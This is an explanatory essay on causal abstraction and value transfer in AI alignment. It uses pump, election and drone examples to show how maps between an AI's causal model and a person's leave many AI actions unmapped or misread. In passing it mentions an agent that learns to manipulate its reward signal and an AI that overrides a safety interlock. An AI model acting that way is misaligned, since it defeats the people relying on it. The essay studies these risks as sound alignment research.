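# AI actions with no counterpart in a human's causal model

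## The AI's model, the human's model and the map between them

Causal abstraction is the theory of when a coarse causal model faithfully summarises a finer one. For example, engineers predict the effect of heating a litre of gas by reasoning about temperature and pressure, without following each of its roughly 10^22 molecules. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) argued that the coarse model can safely replace the finer one only if the two agree about the effects of interventions. Later work tightened this condition.

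The theory bears on a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. A person's values are about things in that person's model of the world, such as patients and votes. An AI system may have a much finer model, and it may be able to act on parts of the world that the person has no words for. Making the system act on human values then requires a value transfer, which uses a map between the two models to turn human preferences into preferences over what the AI can do. But the maps in the literature translate only some of the AI's possible actions. The rest correspond to nothing the person could describe doing, and it matters a good deal whether the dangerous actions are among them.

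Developers seldom write down variables and equations for the AI systems they train, but two theoretical results suggest that capable agents acquire a causal model anyway. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves this for agents with low regret, meaning that they fall only slightly short of the best available policy. An agent that keeps its regret low across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data, and for optimal agents the model is exact. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that pursue goals of several steps, and gives an algorithm that recovers a predictive model of the environment from the agent's policy. The recovered model gets more accurate as the agent performs better or handles more complex goals. Both theorems assume a performance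 bound that real systems may meet only in part. They give decent support for speaking of "the AI's model", but no reason to expect that model to use a person's variables.

### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model describes the world with variables and equations. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) divides the variables into exogenous ones, whose values depend on factors outside the model, and endogenous ones, each of which has an equation that computes its value from the other variables. A context is one setting of all the exogenous variables. In an acyclic model, where no variable influences itself through a chain of others, a context gives each endogenous variable exactly one value, which can be found by solving the equations in order.

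Whether a variable counts as exogenous depends on who is deciding. In an example from *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024), the interest rate is endogenous for the Federal Reserve, which can change it, and exogenous for a company deciding whether to borrow at the current rate.

Here is a small model that can stand for the AI's. Two pumps feed a drug into a single line, the line has a valve, and a patient is at the other end. P1 and P2 are 1 when the respective pump runs. C is 0 while the valve is open, its normal position, and 1 when it is closed. R is 1 if the patient recovers. The exogenous variables E1 and E2 record whether the staff have switched each pump on. The equations are:

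- P1 = E1
- P2 = E2
- C = 0
- R = 1 if at least one pump runs and C = 0; otherwise R = 0

An intervention, written X←x, sets some endogenous variables to chosen values and overrides their equations. All other equations stay the same, so the effects run only forwards through the model. In the context where the staff have switched on only pump 1, the equations give P1 = 1, P2 = 0, C = 0 and R = 1. Under P1←0 the patient does not recover. The same is true under C←1, although pump 1 is still running. R←0 does not change the pumps or the valve, because no arrow leads from recovery to them.

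Rubenstein and colleagues added a list of allowed interventions. In their example, a room has a window and two light bulbs, and nobody can reach the switch but somebody can unscrew the bulbs. The list has four entries: do nothing, remove one bulb, remove the other, or remove both. It doesn't include turning a bulb on. Beckers and Halpern describe the list as the interventions that a modeller cares about for some reason, perhaps because they involve variables under somebody's control. For an AI system, the natural list is everything it can do, and a modeller thinking of a human operator may well write a shorter one.

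### Two maps and one requirement

The person in charge of the patient has a simpler model, in which D is the number of pumps running (0, 1 or 2) and R = 1 exactly when D is at least 1. Its only exogenous variable is the number of pumps the staff have switched on. This is the high-level model, and the model with separate pumps and a valve is the low-level model.

Two functions connect the two models. The state map τ sends each low-level state to a high-level state. In this example, τ(p1, p2, c, r) = (p1 + p2, r), which maps sixteen low-level states to six high-level ones. P1 and P2 form a cluster, a group of low-level variables that together determine one high-level variable. R is its own cluster. The valve belongs to no cluster, so τ discards it. Beckers and Halpern describe such variables as "marginalized away"; a plainer term is "ignored variable". The intervention map ω sends low-level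 interventions to high-level ones. It sends a joint setting of the two pumps, (P1, P2)←(p1, p2), to D←p1 + p2.

The requirement on the pair is easiest to see as two routes from a low-level intervention to a high-level result, which is how Beckers and Halpern explain it. One route intervenes in the low-level model, works out the resulting state, and translates that state upwards with τ. The other translates the intervention upwards with ω and works out the result in the high-level model. Both routes must arrive at the same place. In symbols, for every context e and every allowed intervention i,

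τ(M_L(e, i)) = M_H(τ_E(e), ω(i)),

where M_L(e, i) is the low-level state that follows from i in context e, M_H is its high-level equivalent, and τ_E translates contexts. Rubenstein and colleagues stated the original version for probability distributions: put probabilities on the contexts, and the two routes must give the same distribution over high-level states.

The pump example passes for all four joint settings of the pumps.

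| Low-level intervention | Result (P1, P2, C, R) | Result after τ (D, R) | High-level intervention | Result (D, R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (P1, P2)←(0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | D←0 | (0, 0) |
| (P1, P2)←(1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1) | D←1 | (1, 1) |
| (P1, P2)←(0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1) | D←1 | (1, 1) |
| (P1, P2)←(1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (2, 1) | D←2 | (2, 1) |

Two different low-level interventions count as D←1, which is harmless because the patient recovers equally well on either pump. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) states the general rule, the Abstract Invariance Condition, that a model may not merge two values with different downstream effects. If the second pump held salt water, counting pumps would break this rule. Medical researchers broke it in practice when they treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Their trials contradicted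 one another because total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. Two diets could therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite results. Rubenstein and colleagues use this episode to show that when a state map is invalid, people working only at the high level get inconsistent experimental results.

The valve can also disappear because the person never thought of closing it. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that an acyclic model can drop a variable and lose nothing about the remaining ones, provided that no allowed intervention touches it. The person's model was therefore right about every action the person had considered. Rubenstein and colleagues also warn that their examples of exact agreement would fail if the low-level model allowed more interventions. Allowing C←1, which closes the valve, produces such a failure.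 With both pumps on, it leads to the low-level state (1, 1, 1, 0), which τ translates as two pumps running and no recovery, and no setting of D yields that pair.

Starting pump 1 and leaving pump 2 alone raises a different problem. After P1←1, D is 1 or 2, depending on whether the staff had already switched on pump 2, so no intervention of the form D←d matches it. Halpern and Piermont also allow conditional actions such as "if φ then A else B", where φ is a statement about the values of variables, but these do not help. Suppose D is 1 beforehand. If pump 1 was running, P1←1 changes nothing; if pump 2 was running, D rises to 2. The high-level model does not record which pump was running, so no φ about its variables can distinguish the two cases.

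Beckers and Halpern encountered the same problem in an election example. Ninety-nine voters fall into three groups of 33, and a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The high-level model keeps only each group's total vote and the winner. Running an advertisement has a clear counterpart in that model, but they say it is unclear which high-level intervention should correspond to making voter number 3 vote in favour, and they leave such interventions off the allowed list. That is reasonable for a political scientist, but less so if the low-level model belongs to an AI system that can influence individual voters.

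An unmapped intervention is a low-level intervention on which ω is undefined, or which the allowed list leaves out. Such interventions are an ordinary feature of the theory. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) takes the agreement of the two routes as the fundamental rule of abstraction, and it defines maps from low-level to high-level interventions as partial. It also reports that the field has no consensus on which of several closely related definitions suits which situation. These definitions differ in what they leave unmapped.

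### What a value transfer could carry

"Human values" could mean several things when defined in terms of a causal model, and the map has to do something different for each.

The least demanding version transfers utilities defined on states. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) assigns utilities to whole worlds, which are complete settings of the endogenous variables, rather than to individual variables. In the pump model, each of the six pairs (D, R) gets a utility. If recovery adds 10 and each running pump subtracts 1, the utility is U(D, R) = 10R − D. Composing U with the state map τ gives a utility for each of the sixteen low-level states, because τ is defined on all of them. An action can then be scored by its predicted low-level result without using ω, which may be called outcome evaluation. All of this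 assumes that the person cares about nothing that τ discards.

A transfer could instead carry preferences over actions. Halpern and Piermont start from a decision maker who ranks interventions, including conditional ones, and ask when the ranking makes sense as a judgement about causes and effects. They show that if it satisfies certain axioms, there exist a causal model, a probability p on contexts and a utility U on outcomes such that the person prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher expected utility,

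Σ p(e) · U(result of A in e) > Σ p(e) · U(result of B in e),

with both sums running over all contexts e. With the utilities above, the person ranks D←1 first (worth 9), then D←2 (worth 8), then D←0 (worth 0). The intervention map carries this ranking down to the four joint settings of the pumps. About P1←1 the ranking is silent, since the person never ranked anything that corresponds to it.

On mapped interventions where the two routes agree, transferring a person's ranking of actions gives the same result as transferring their utilities, as long as the utility depends only on the high-level state and the probabilities on contexts match. Elsewhere the choice makes a large difference, because a preference over actions mixes what people want with what they believe. A nurse who wrongly thought that recovery takes two pumps would rank D←2 first. An AI that copied her ranking would copy her mistake,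 whereas copying her utilities would leave it free to use its better knowledge of pumps. Halpern and Piermont's theorem suggests a way to recover the utility from the ranking, though the causal model behind a ranking is unique only under further conditions.

Judgements that depend on how a result came about are the hardest to carry from one model to the other. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. Most people accept pulling the lever. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main line, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the loop. The outcome is the same, but people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in this case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner capture part of the difference with a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if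 it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. In the loop case, a trolley that missed the man would go on to kill the five, so the plan to save them depends on hitting him.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that must choose which of two neighbouring camps to bomb, without knowing which holds refugees and which holds rebels. It bombs the refugees, whom the rebels were about to kill anyway. The same people would have died whichever camp it bombed, yet the drone seems to have harmed the refugees. The paper's definition of harm gives the same result. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default utility, and the test for causation may hold other variables at their actual values while removing the event. The rebels' attack killed nobody, because the bomb came first. If that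 fact is held fixed and the bomb is removed, the refugees live, so the bomb counts as a cause of their deaths.

A test like this needs variables for the intermediate steps, which a state map tends to drop. Suppose the AI closes the valve while both pumps run. In the low-level model, the closed valve caused the patient's failure to recover, because reopening it returns R to 1. The state map carries the bad outcome into the person's high-level model but drops the valve. That model then has no candidate for the cause, since two running pumps should have produced a recovery.

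### De Blanc's ontological crisis

The worry that values might not survive a change of model is older than the theory of causal abstraction. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose programmers define its utility function over the states of an ontology, the model it uses to predict its environment. Later the agent replaces that ontology with a better one. For example, suppose its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent now faces an ontological crisis, in which its utility function no longer applies to anything it represents and it cannot plan until someone repairs the function.

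De Blanc proposes a map φ from the states of the new ontology to those of the old, so that the old utility function U can score every new state by scoring its translation, written U∘φ. If the map is uncertain, it sends a new state to a probability distribution over old ones. Utility could instead be defined over the agent's raw inputs, which remain defined whatever theory the agent adopts. De Blanc rejects this option because the builders care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for the world that the agent might learn to manipulate.

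His models are simple machines with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and another matrix gives the probability of each observation in each state. He looks for φ and a second map in the opposite direction. Translating a new state into the old ontology, applying x there and translating back should predict, as nearly as possible, what x does in the new ontology. The same should hold the other way round, and the two models should also make similar predictions about observations. He adds up the errors, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another), and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total. This resembles the requirement that two routes agree, but allows for error.

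De Blanc tried the method on an agent whose model is a corridor of four cells and whose goal is to be at the right-hand end. The real corridor has five cells. The best result from ten runs of the search matched each end to the same end of the old corridor, matched the second and fourth cells to the old second and third, and split the middle cell almost evenly between those two (0.503 and 0.496). The translated utility is 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, as desired. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

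De Blanc's method depends on the assumption that the agent's possible outputs, its "motor alphabet", are a fixed property of its body. He sets aside models whose alphabets differ. Moving left is the same action x in the four-cell and five-cell corridors, though each model has its own matrix for it. In the vocabulary of causal abstraction, his intervention map is the identity, so unmapped actions cannot arise in his setting. He mentions agents whose motors have been replaced, but leaves that case to future extensions of the method.

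The AI at the pumps is in the opposite position. The state map gives each of its states a high-level description and hence a utility, but the AI can take actions that have no counterpart in the person's model, such as starting one particular pump or closing a valve that the model does not contain. The map does not translate these actions, which leaves open how to value them.

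## Working out which interventions each definition maps

Starting pump 1 while leaving pump 2 alone (P1←1) and closing the valve (C←1) are good test cases. Neither has an obvious counterpart in the person's model. Under every definition, P1←1 has no counterpart. Depending on the definition, C←1 maps to "prevent the recovery", maps to "do nothing", or has no counterpart.

### A list that the modeller draws up

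Rubenstein and colleagues call their relation between two models an exact transformation. Each model has its own list of allowed interventions, and the two routes must agree, in the probabilistic form given earlier, for everything on the low-level list. The intervention map ω from the low-level list to the high-level one must also meet three conditions:

- It is total, so every intervention on the low-level list has a counterpart.
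- It is surjective, so every intervention on the high-level list is the counterpart of something. If people can physically carry out the low-level interventions, they can then carry out the high-level ones too.
- It preserves order. If one intervention does everything another does and perhaps more, the same holds of their counterparts. Closing the valve with both pumps on includes turning both pumps on, so its counterpart must include D←2.

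Totality doesn't guarantee that every intervention has a counterpart, because the modeller chooses which interventions the map must cover and has to leave out any without one. Rubenstein and colleagues give a quick way to spot some of these. Every high-level intervention except "do nothing" holds at least one variable constant, so if a low-level intervention leaves every high-level variable fluctuating, only "do nothing" could match it.

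Stopping pump 1 (P1←0) is such a case, assuming that "do nothing" is on the list and all four contexts have positive probability. After P1←0, D is 0 or 1 depending on pump 2, and R varies with D, so no setting of D or R matches. "Do nothing" doesn't match either, because both pumps sometimes run when there is no intervention. Starting pump 1 also has no match. No setting of D matches it, and under any intervention that leaves D alone, D is sometimes 0, which never happens after pump 1 is started.

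A setting of R reproduces the effect of closing the valve, though no setting of D does. After C←1, the pumps run as the staff left them and the patient does not recover, which is exactly what the person's model predicts for R←0. The modeller can therefore map C←1 to R←0, and "run both pumps and close the valve" to (D, R)←(2, 0). With this choice of ω, the person's model is an exact transformation of the AI's model on the ten interventions that set both pumps or neither, and that close the valve or leave it alone.

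The list cannot grow much further, though. Suppose it also contained (C, R)←(1, 1), which closes the valve and makes the patient recover anyway. The only counterpart with the right effects is R←1. But (C, R)←(1, 1) includes C←1, so R←1 would have to include the counterpart of C←1, which is R←0, and that is impossible.

Whether a transformation is exact can also depend on the probabilities of the contexts. Suppose the staff always run pump 2. Then P1←1 always leads to D = 2 and P1←0 always leads to D = 1, so an exact transformation exists if the only allowed interventions are these two and "do nothing". It stops being exact the first time somebody switches pump 2 off. Beckers and Halpern construct an extreme case in which two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other, because the only allowed intervention is "do nothing" and each distribution puts all its weight on one context.

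They fix this with the uniform transformation, which requires the same τ and ω to work for every distribution on the contexts. They prove that this is equivalent to the earlier context-by-context requirement, with its context map τ_E. The uniform version is the safer requirement for an AI system, since the system may meet contexts to which its designers gave no weight.

### Deriving the map from the states

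Beckers and Halpern also object that a freely chosen ω can hide real differences between models. They describe two models with binary variables X1 and X2, where X2 copies X1 in the first and has an independent source in the second. The state map τ is the identity. The allowed interventions in the first model set X1, and those in the second set both variables to the same value. If ω sends X1←1 to (X1, X2)←(1, 1), each model is a uniform transformation of the other. Yet setting X1 alone in both models would reveal the difference. When τ is the identity, they argue, one would expect ω to be the identity too. Sending C←1 to R←0 is open to a similar objection, because the AI acts on the valve, while the counterpart is an action on the patient.

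They therefore derive ω from τ. For a setting x of some variables X, let

Rst(V, x) = the set of all complete states of V that agree with x on X.

The derived map, written ω_τ, is then

ω_τ(X←x) = Y←y exactly when τ(Rst(V_L, x)) = Rst(V_H, y),

where V_L and V_H are the low-level and high-level variables. In words: take every low-level state in which X has the value x, and translate each of them with τ. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which some Y has the value y, then Y←y is the counterpart. There can be at most one. If no Y and y fit, ω_τ is undefined.

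Three pump interventions show the possible results.

- (P1, P2)←(1, 0) is compatible with four low-level states, because C and R remain free. They translate to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are exactly the high-level states with D = 1. The counterpart is D←1.
- P1←1 is compatible with eight states, which translate to (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 1). In the person's model, an intervention leaves six states open if it sets nothing, three if it sets R, two if it sets D and one if it sets both. None leaves four, so ω_τ is undefined.
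- C←1 is also compatible with eight states, but these translate to all six high-level states. The counterpart is "do nothing".

The formula uses τ and the variables' possible values but not the equations, so the compatible states include ones that would never arise by themselves, such as a recovery with the valve closed. An intervention may therefore have a counterpart under ω_τ that predicts the wrong result.

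The result also depends on the range of values. Suppose each pump has a flow rate between 0 and 10, and D is the total flow. Then P1←5 leaves totals from 5 to 15 possible, so ω_τ is undefined. If the rates can be any real number, P1←5 leaves every total possible, so the formula gives "do nothing", even though setting the rate normally changes the total.

Beckers and Halpern give a physical example of this. Their low-level model has an object's velocity, height and mass, and their high-level model has its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass maps to "do nothing", because suitable velocities and heights can still produce any pair of energies. Yet doubling the mass of an object at a given speed and height doubles both energies. They therefore leave interventions on mass alone off the allowed list. The same problem arises, apparently unnoticed, in another of their examples, which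 averages groups of real-valued variables. They say that ω_τ is defined there only when an intervention sets a whole group, but by their own formula, setting a single variable of a larger group also maps to "do nothing".

A τ-abstraction uses the derived map, ω_τ, and must meet three conditions. First, τ reaches every high-level state. Second, some context map that reaches every high-level context makes the two routes agree for every allowed intervention. Third, the high-level list contains exactly the counterparts, under ω_τ, of the interventions on the low-level list. The modeller still draws up the low-level list but no longer chooses the counterparts. Starting pump 1 alone cannot go on the low-level list. Closing the valve could, but the two routes would then disagree, so the modeller has to leave it off.

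### Strong abstraction and ignored variables

Under strong abstraction, the modeller no longer chooses which interventions to list. The low-level list must contain every intervention on which ω_τ is defined, and the counterparts of these interventions must include every possible high-level intervention.

The second requirement can fail on its own. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the low-level model is a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, and the high-level model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. Setting only the upper count to 5,000 has no low-level equivalent, because it would make all 2,500 pixels in the upper left quarter black, and the left count could then no longer take every value. The mismatch here is reversed, since a person can describe an intervention that nobody can carry out.

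Beckers and Halpern say that strong abstraction "takes more seriously all potential interventions in a model", but this is true only of interventions on which ω_τ is defined. The definition places no condition on the others, so they cannot disqualify a model as a strong abstraction.

A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction whose state map determines the value of each high-level variable from its own cluster of low-level variables. The clusters are non-empty and don't overlap, and some low-level variables may be ignored. Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most common form in practice. They conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under some minor technical conditions. Lorenz and Tull still treat the conjecture as open.

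The definition implies a strict condition on ignored variables, and the derivation takes four steps. Let Z be any set of ignored variables and z any values for them.

1. τ does not depend on Z, so fixing Z at z rules out no high-level state.
2. "Do nothing" is the only high-level intervention that rules out no state, so it is the counterpart of Z←z.
3. A strong abstraction must predict every mapped intervention correctly. In every context e, the result of Z←z must therefore translate to what the high-level model predicts for "do nothing".
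4. The result of really doing nothing must translate to the same prediction. Hence τ(M_L(e, Z←z)) = τ(M_L(e, ∅)), where ∅ is the empty intervention.

So setting an ignored variable cannot change any high-level variable in any context. The same holds when Z←z is added to any other mapped intervention X←x, because the combined intervention has the same counterpart as X←x alone.

If a person's model were a constructive abstraction of an AI's model in this sense, no action that touched only things the person overlooks could affect anything the person represents. This guarantee would be useful for a value transfer, but few human models could qualify. The valve disqualifies the nurse's model, and much less serious omissions would too. Suppose the AI's model also had a variable F for whether the drug is flowing into the patient, and R equalled F. A nurse who ignored F would only be leaving out an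 intermediate step, but her model would fail because F←0 stops the recovery. Anyone who knows that a switch turns on a lamp but never thinks about the current in the wire has a model that fails in the same way.

### Counting the pump interventions

Each of the four low-level variables can be set to 0, set to 1 or left alone, so there are 3^4 = 81 interventions, including "do nothing". Settings of R carry over unchanged and settings of C disappear, so only the pumps determine whether ω_τ is defined. For each way of treating the pumps, there are nine ways of treating C and R.

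| Pumps | Ways to do it | Interventions | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither set | 1 | 9 | Leaves D alone |
| Exactly one set | 4 | 36 | Undefined |
| Both set | 4 | 36 | Sets D to p1 + p2 |

So 36 interventions are unmapped and 45 are mapped. Of the 45, the person's model predicts 41 correctly in every context. The other four are misread:

- C←1
- (P1, P2, C)←(1, 0, 1)
- (P1, P2, C)←(0, 1, 1)
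- (P1, P2, C)←(1, 1, 1)

All four interventions close the valve and leave R alone. The model's predictions for the last three are wrong in every context. Its prediction for C←1 is right only when the staff have switched on neither pump, because the patient would not have recovered anyway. The valve causes no prediction errors for interventions that set R, because setting R overrides the valve's effect.

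The person's model has twelve possible interventions (D set to one of three values or left alone, R set to one of two or left alone), and each has a counterpart. The model therefore meets half of the definition of strong abstraction, but the four misread interventions violate the other half. If the modeller removes those four from the list, the remaining 41 make the person's model a τ-abstraction.

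A cruder model gives a map with no gaps. It replaces D with a variable A that is 1 when at least one pump runs and 0 otherwise. Every intervention then fixes A at 0, fixes it at 1 or leaves it free, and the person's model has a counterpart for each.

| High-level variable for the pumps | Unmapped | Misread | Correct in every context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number running (D) | 36 | 4 | 41 |
| At least one running (A) | 0 | 24 | 57 |

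The cruder model gets more interventions right, but it also misreads more of them, 24 instead of 4. Starting pump 1 now counts as A←1, and that prediction holds as long as the valve is open. Stopping pump 1 counts as "do nothing", which is wrong whenever pump 1 was the only pump running. Misread interventions are arguably worse than unmapped ones, because an AI can at least notice when an intervention has no counterpart, while a misread one gives it a wrong answer that looks like any other. A complete intervention map is therefore weak evidence that a value transfer is safe.

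### Thirty-three voters and one total

As clusters grow, unmapped interventions soon vastly outnumber mapped ones. Beckers and Halpern's election example has three groups of 33 voters, and the high-level model represents each group only by its total vote. Within one group, there are 3^33, or about 5.6 × 10^15, ways to set some of the votes and leave the rest alone.

If an intervention sets k of the votes, the total can still take 34 − k different values. For a counterpart to exist, that number must be 1 (the total is fixed) or 34 (the total is completely free). So the intervention has to set all 33 votes, which it can do in 2^33 ways, or none of them. The share of mapped interventions is

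(2^33 + 1) / 3^33 ≈ 1.5 × 10^-6,

or about 1.5 in a million. For all 99 voters together the share is about 4 × 10^-18. The same formula with n in place of 33 covers any cluster of n binary variables that the high-level model knows only by its sum.

| Size of cluster | Share of interventions with a counterpart |
|---|---|
| 2 (the pumps) | 56% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 0.03% |
| 33 | 0.00015% |

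None of this counts against the high-level model under the definitions. Beckers and Halpern say that the election example becomes a constructive abstraction once the modeller adds the missing whole-group interventions to the lists. So a map can satisfy the strictest of their definitions while covering almost nothing an AI could do to individual voters.

These shares are not probabilities, because they count every intervention once, however unlikely or unimportant it is. A system that writes to voters individually would nearly always make interventions that have no counterpart, while a campaign that could only address whole groups would never make one. The shares also depend on how the high-level model describes the group. If it recorded only which side had a majority among the 33 voters, every intervention would have a counterpart, as with A in the pump example. Making 16 of the voters vote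 yes would then count as "do nothing", since the other 17 could still outvote them.

### Low-level states with no description

So far every low-level state has had a high-level description, even where interventions had no counterpart. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. The paper is about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network computes in terms of a simpler algorithm that people can follow. It derives the intervention map with the same formula, though it also allows more general changes to a model than setting variables. But it allows the state map to be partial, so the map for a cluster may be undefined on some of the cluster's settings, whereas Beckers and Halpern require it to be total.

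In deriving the intervention map, Geiger and colleagues treat an equation such as τ(S) = T as false if even one state in the set S has no translation. Suppose each pump had a third setting, reverse, and the person had no description for a state in which a pump runs in reverse. There would then be 144 interventions, and only the 36 that set each pump to 0 or 1 would have a counterpart. Interventions that put a pump in reverse would have none. Neither would those that leave a pump alone, even "do nothing", because the formula covers every value a free pump could take, including reverse.

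A partial state map τ also affects the utilities, since a state with no translation gets no score. The value transfer can then have gaps for outcomes as well as interventions, whereas a total τ confines the gaps to interventions.

Geiger and colleagues also show that any such map between models breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values. In the original pump example, the first operation drops the valve, the second merges P1 and P2 into one variable with four values, and the third merges the values (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dropping the valve accounts for all four misread interventions, and merging the pumps accounts for all 36 unmapped ones. Geiger and colleagues remark that their definition of dropping essentially guarantees that high-level effects are insensitive to the dropped variables. The valve violates this condition, which is the same one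 derived above in four steps.

### Maps that run upward and maps that run downward

Lorenz and Tull separate two ideas that earlier papers had treated as one. They start from queries, which are things one can compute from a model, such as the effect of an intervention. A concrete query, such as the effect of D←1, includes a value, while an abstract query, such as the effect of setting D, leaves the value open.

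An upward abstraction has a partial map from low-level queries to high-level ones, like the maps ω discussed so far. A downward abstraction instead maps every high-level query to a low-level one. Both require the two routes to agree. A downward map must cover every intervention in the person's model, but it places no condition on low-level interventions that implement no high-level one, and these include most of what the AI can do.

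How much this requires depends on the queries. The general definition requires only one low-level query for each high-level query, so with concrete queries, one implementation of D←1 is enough, such as running pump 1 alone. The person's model could then pass even if pump 2 held salt water, as long as all the queries were about settings of D.

Lorenz and Tull's definition of constructive abstraction is stricter because it uses abstract queries. It maps "set D" to "set P1 and P2", and the models must agree for every pair of values. Running pump 2 alone must therefore work as well as running pump 1 alone, which rules out the salt water. Every way of setting the whole cluster must correctly implement a human-level intervention, so one correct implementation per intervention is not enough.

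They then derive an upward map from the downward one. Setting a whole cluster to the values s corresponds to setting its high-level variable to τ(s), and no other intervention has a counterpart. In the pump example, this leaves 15 mapped interventions, which set both pumps or neither, may or may not set R, and never set the valve. All 15 predictions are correct. The other 66 interventions, including C←1, are unmapped.

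So the person's model is a constructive abstraction by Lorenz and Tull's definition but not by Beckers and Halpern's, even though Lorenz and Tull cite the older definition as their source. The model of the nurse who ignores the drug flow F also meets Lorenz and Tull's definition. Their definition is therefore far more usable for ordinary human models, but it lacks the older one's guarantee about ignored variables. Someone who claims that a person's model is a constructive abstraction of an AI's model needs to say which definition they mean.

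Lorenz and Tull also use "strong" in a different sense. Their strong abstraction must cover every high-level intervention that sets variables, but the modeller can freely choose ω and the list of low-level interventions. They also drop the condition that ω preserves order. All 45 interventions that set both pumps or neither can then have correct counterparts, with R←0 standing in for the closed valve. The 36 that set exactly one pump still have none, whatever ω the modeller chooses.

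Interchange abstraction, a still weaker relation, requires the models to agree only when an intervention sets clusters to values they would take under some input to the low-level model. Lorenz and Tull justify it by noting that arbitrary settings are hard to check in practice. But suppose an interlock keeps pump 2 off whenever pump 1 runs. No input then produces the setting (1, 1), so the models need not agree about it. If a double dose would kill the patient, a high-level model that predicts recovery could still qualify as an interchange abstraction, and an AI able to override the interlock could turn on both pumps.

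These differences would affect a value transfer. Suppose both pumps are running and the AI considers closing the valve. With the utility 10R − D from earlier, the true result is worth −2, because two pumps run and the patient does not recover. The table gives the value each intervention map would assign if the AI looked up the counterpart and used the person's model to predict its result.

| Intervention map | Start pump 1 only | Close the valve | Value of closing the valve |
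|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the modeller, as in an exact transformation | No counterpart | R←0 | −2 |
| Derived from τ, as in Beckers and Halpern | No counterpart | "Do nothing" | 8 |
| Whole clusters only, as in Lorenz and Tull | No counterpart | No counterpart | None |

The value of 8 is the dangerous one because it makes closing the valve look exactly as good as leaving the patient's treatment alone. It also makes the person's model fail Beckers and Halpern's definition of strong abstraction, but nobody can detect that failure from the map ω_τ alone. Someone has to compare the two models' predictions for C←1.

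## Sorting the interventions that are left out or misread

Starting pump 1 alone is unmapped, whereas closing the valve is misread under the map that Beckers and Halpern derive from the states. The difference matters for any repair because someone who learned which pumps the staff had switched on could translate starting pump 1 into the person's terms, but no such information would add a valve to the person's model.

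### Actions and interventions

Causal abstraction translates interventions, which are operations that replace some of a model's equations, but an AI system performs actions, which happen in places such as a hospital or a polling station. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) formally separates the two. It describes the world as a set of available actions, each with a probability distribution over what one would then observe, and does not assume that a causal model produces these distributions. A separate function, called an interpretation, assigns each action a set of interventions in the model, which can have several members or none.

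One intervention usually covers many actions. Rubenstein and colleagues note that flipping the switch and taking out the bulb both count as setting a light to "off", although only taking out the bulb leaves the switch useless to the next person. A model that records only whether a patient had cataract surgery likewise treats all such surgeries as the same intervention, regardless of the surgeon, time of day or equipment.

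People can also disagree about which intervention an action carried out. Jørgensen and colleagues open with a dialogue in which Sofia believes that A causes B and asks Omar to test this by setting B to 5. Her model predicts that A will keep its usual spread of values. After Omar acts, B is 5 and A is always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. The standard theory gives no criterion for deciding whether she can say this, and if such replies are always allowed, no experiment can count against her model.

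An intervention map ω starts from low-level interventions, so it presupposes an answer to this question. Jørgensen and colleagues object that answering it seems to require a model at a still lower level, and then another below that. They make an exception for neural networks, where researchers know exactly what it means to set a neuron's activation. The exception helps little here, because an AI system acts on pumps and voters outside the network, and somebody still has to match those actions with settings of variables.

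### A sorting procedure

Sorting therefore has to begin with an action. The steps below use the derived map ω_τ.

1. Try to write the action as a setting of endogenous variables to constants in the AI's model. If no setting reproduces what the action does, in every context and alongside other interventions, it is an outside action.
2. Look up the counterpart. If there is none, take the high-level variables that the intervention touches and list the low-level variables from which τ computes them. If each of these feeds only one high-level variable, the intervention is a partial setting. If some feed two or more, it is an overlapping setting.
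3. If there is a counterpart, compare the two models' predictions in every context. If they always agree, the intervention is fine. If a high-level variable comes out wrong, check whether the error arrives through a variable that the counterpart sets. If it does not, the intervention is a false null, meaning that the map treats a change as no change. If it does, the person's model has merged causes that have different effects.

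In the pump model, all 36 unmapped interventions are partial settings and all four misread ones are false nulls, so the other classes have to be illustrated with other examples.

### Partial settings: one voter among 99

In the election model, the intervention X3←1 makes voter 3 vote in favour. The first group of 33 voters can then have any total except 0. Because the intervention neither fixes that total nor leaves it completely free, it has no counterpart in the human's model.

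Suppose 20 members of the group would have voted in favour anyway. If voter 3 is one of them, X3←1 changes nothing; otherwise, the total rises to 21. The effect can also be large. If 49 of the 99 voters favour the proposition and voter 3 opposes it, X3←1 gives the proposition a majority.

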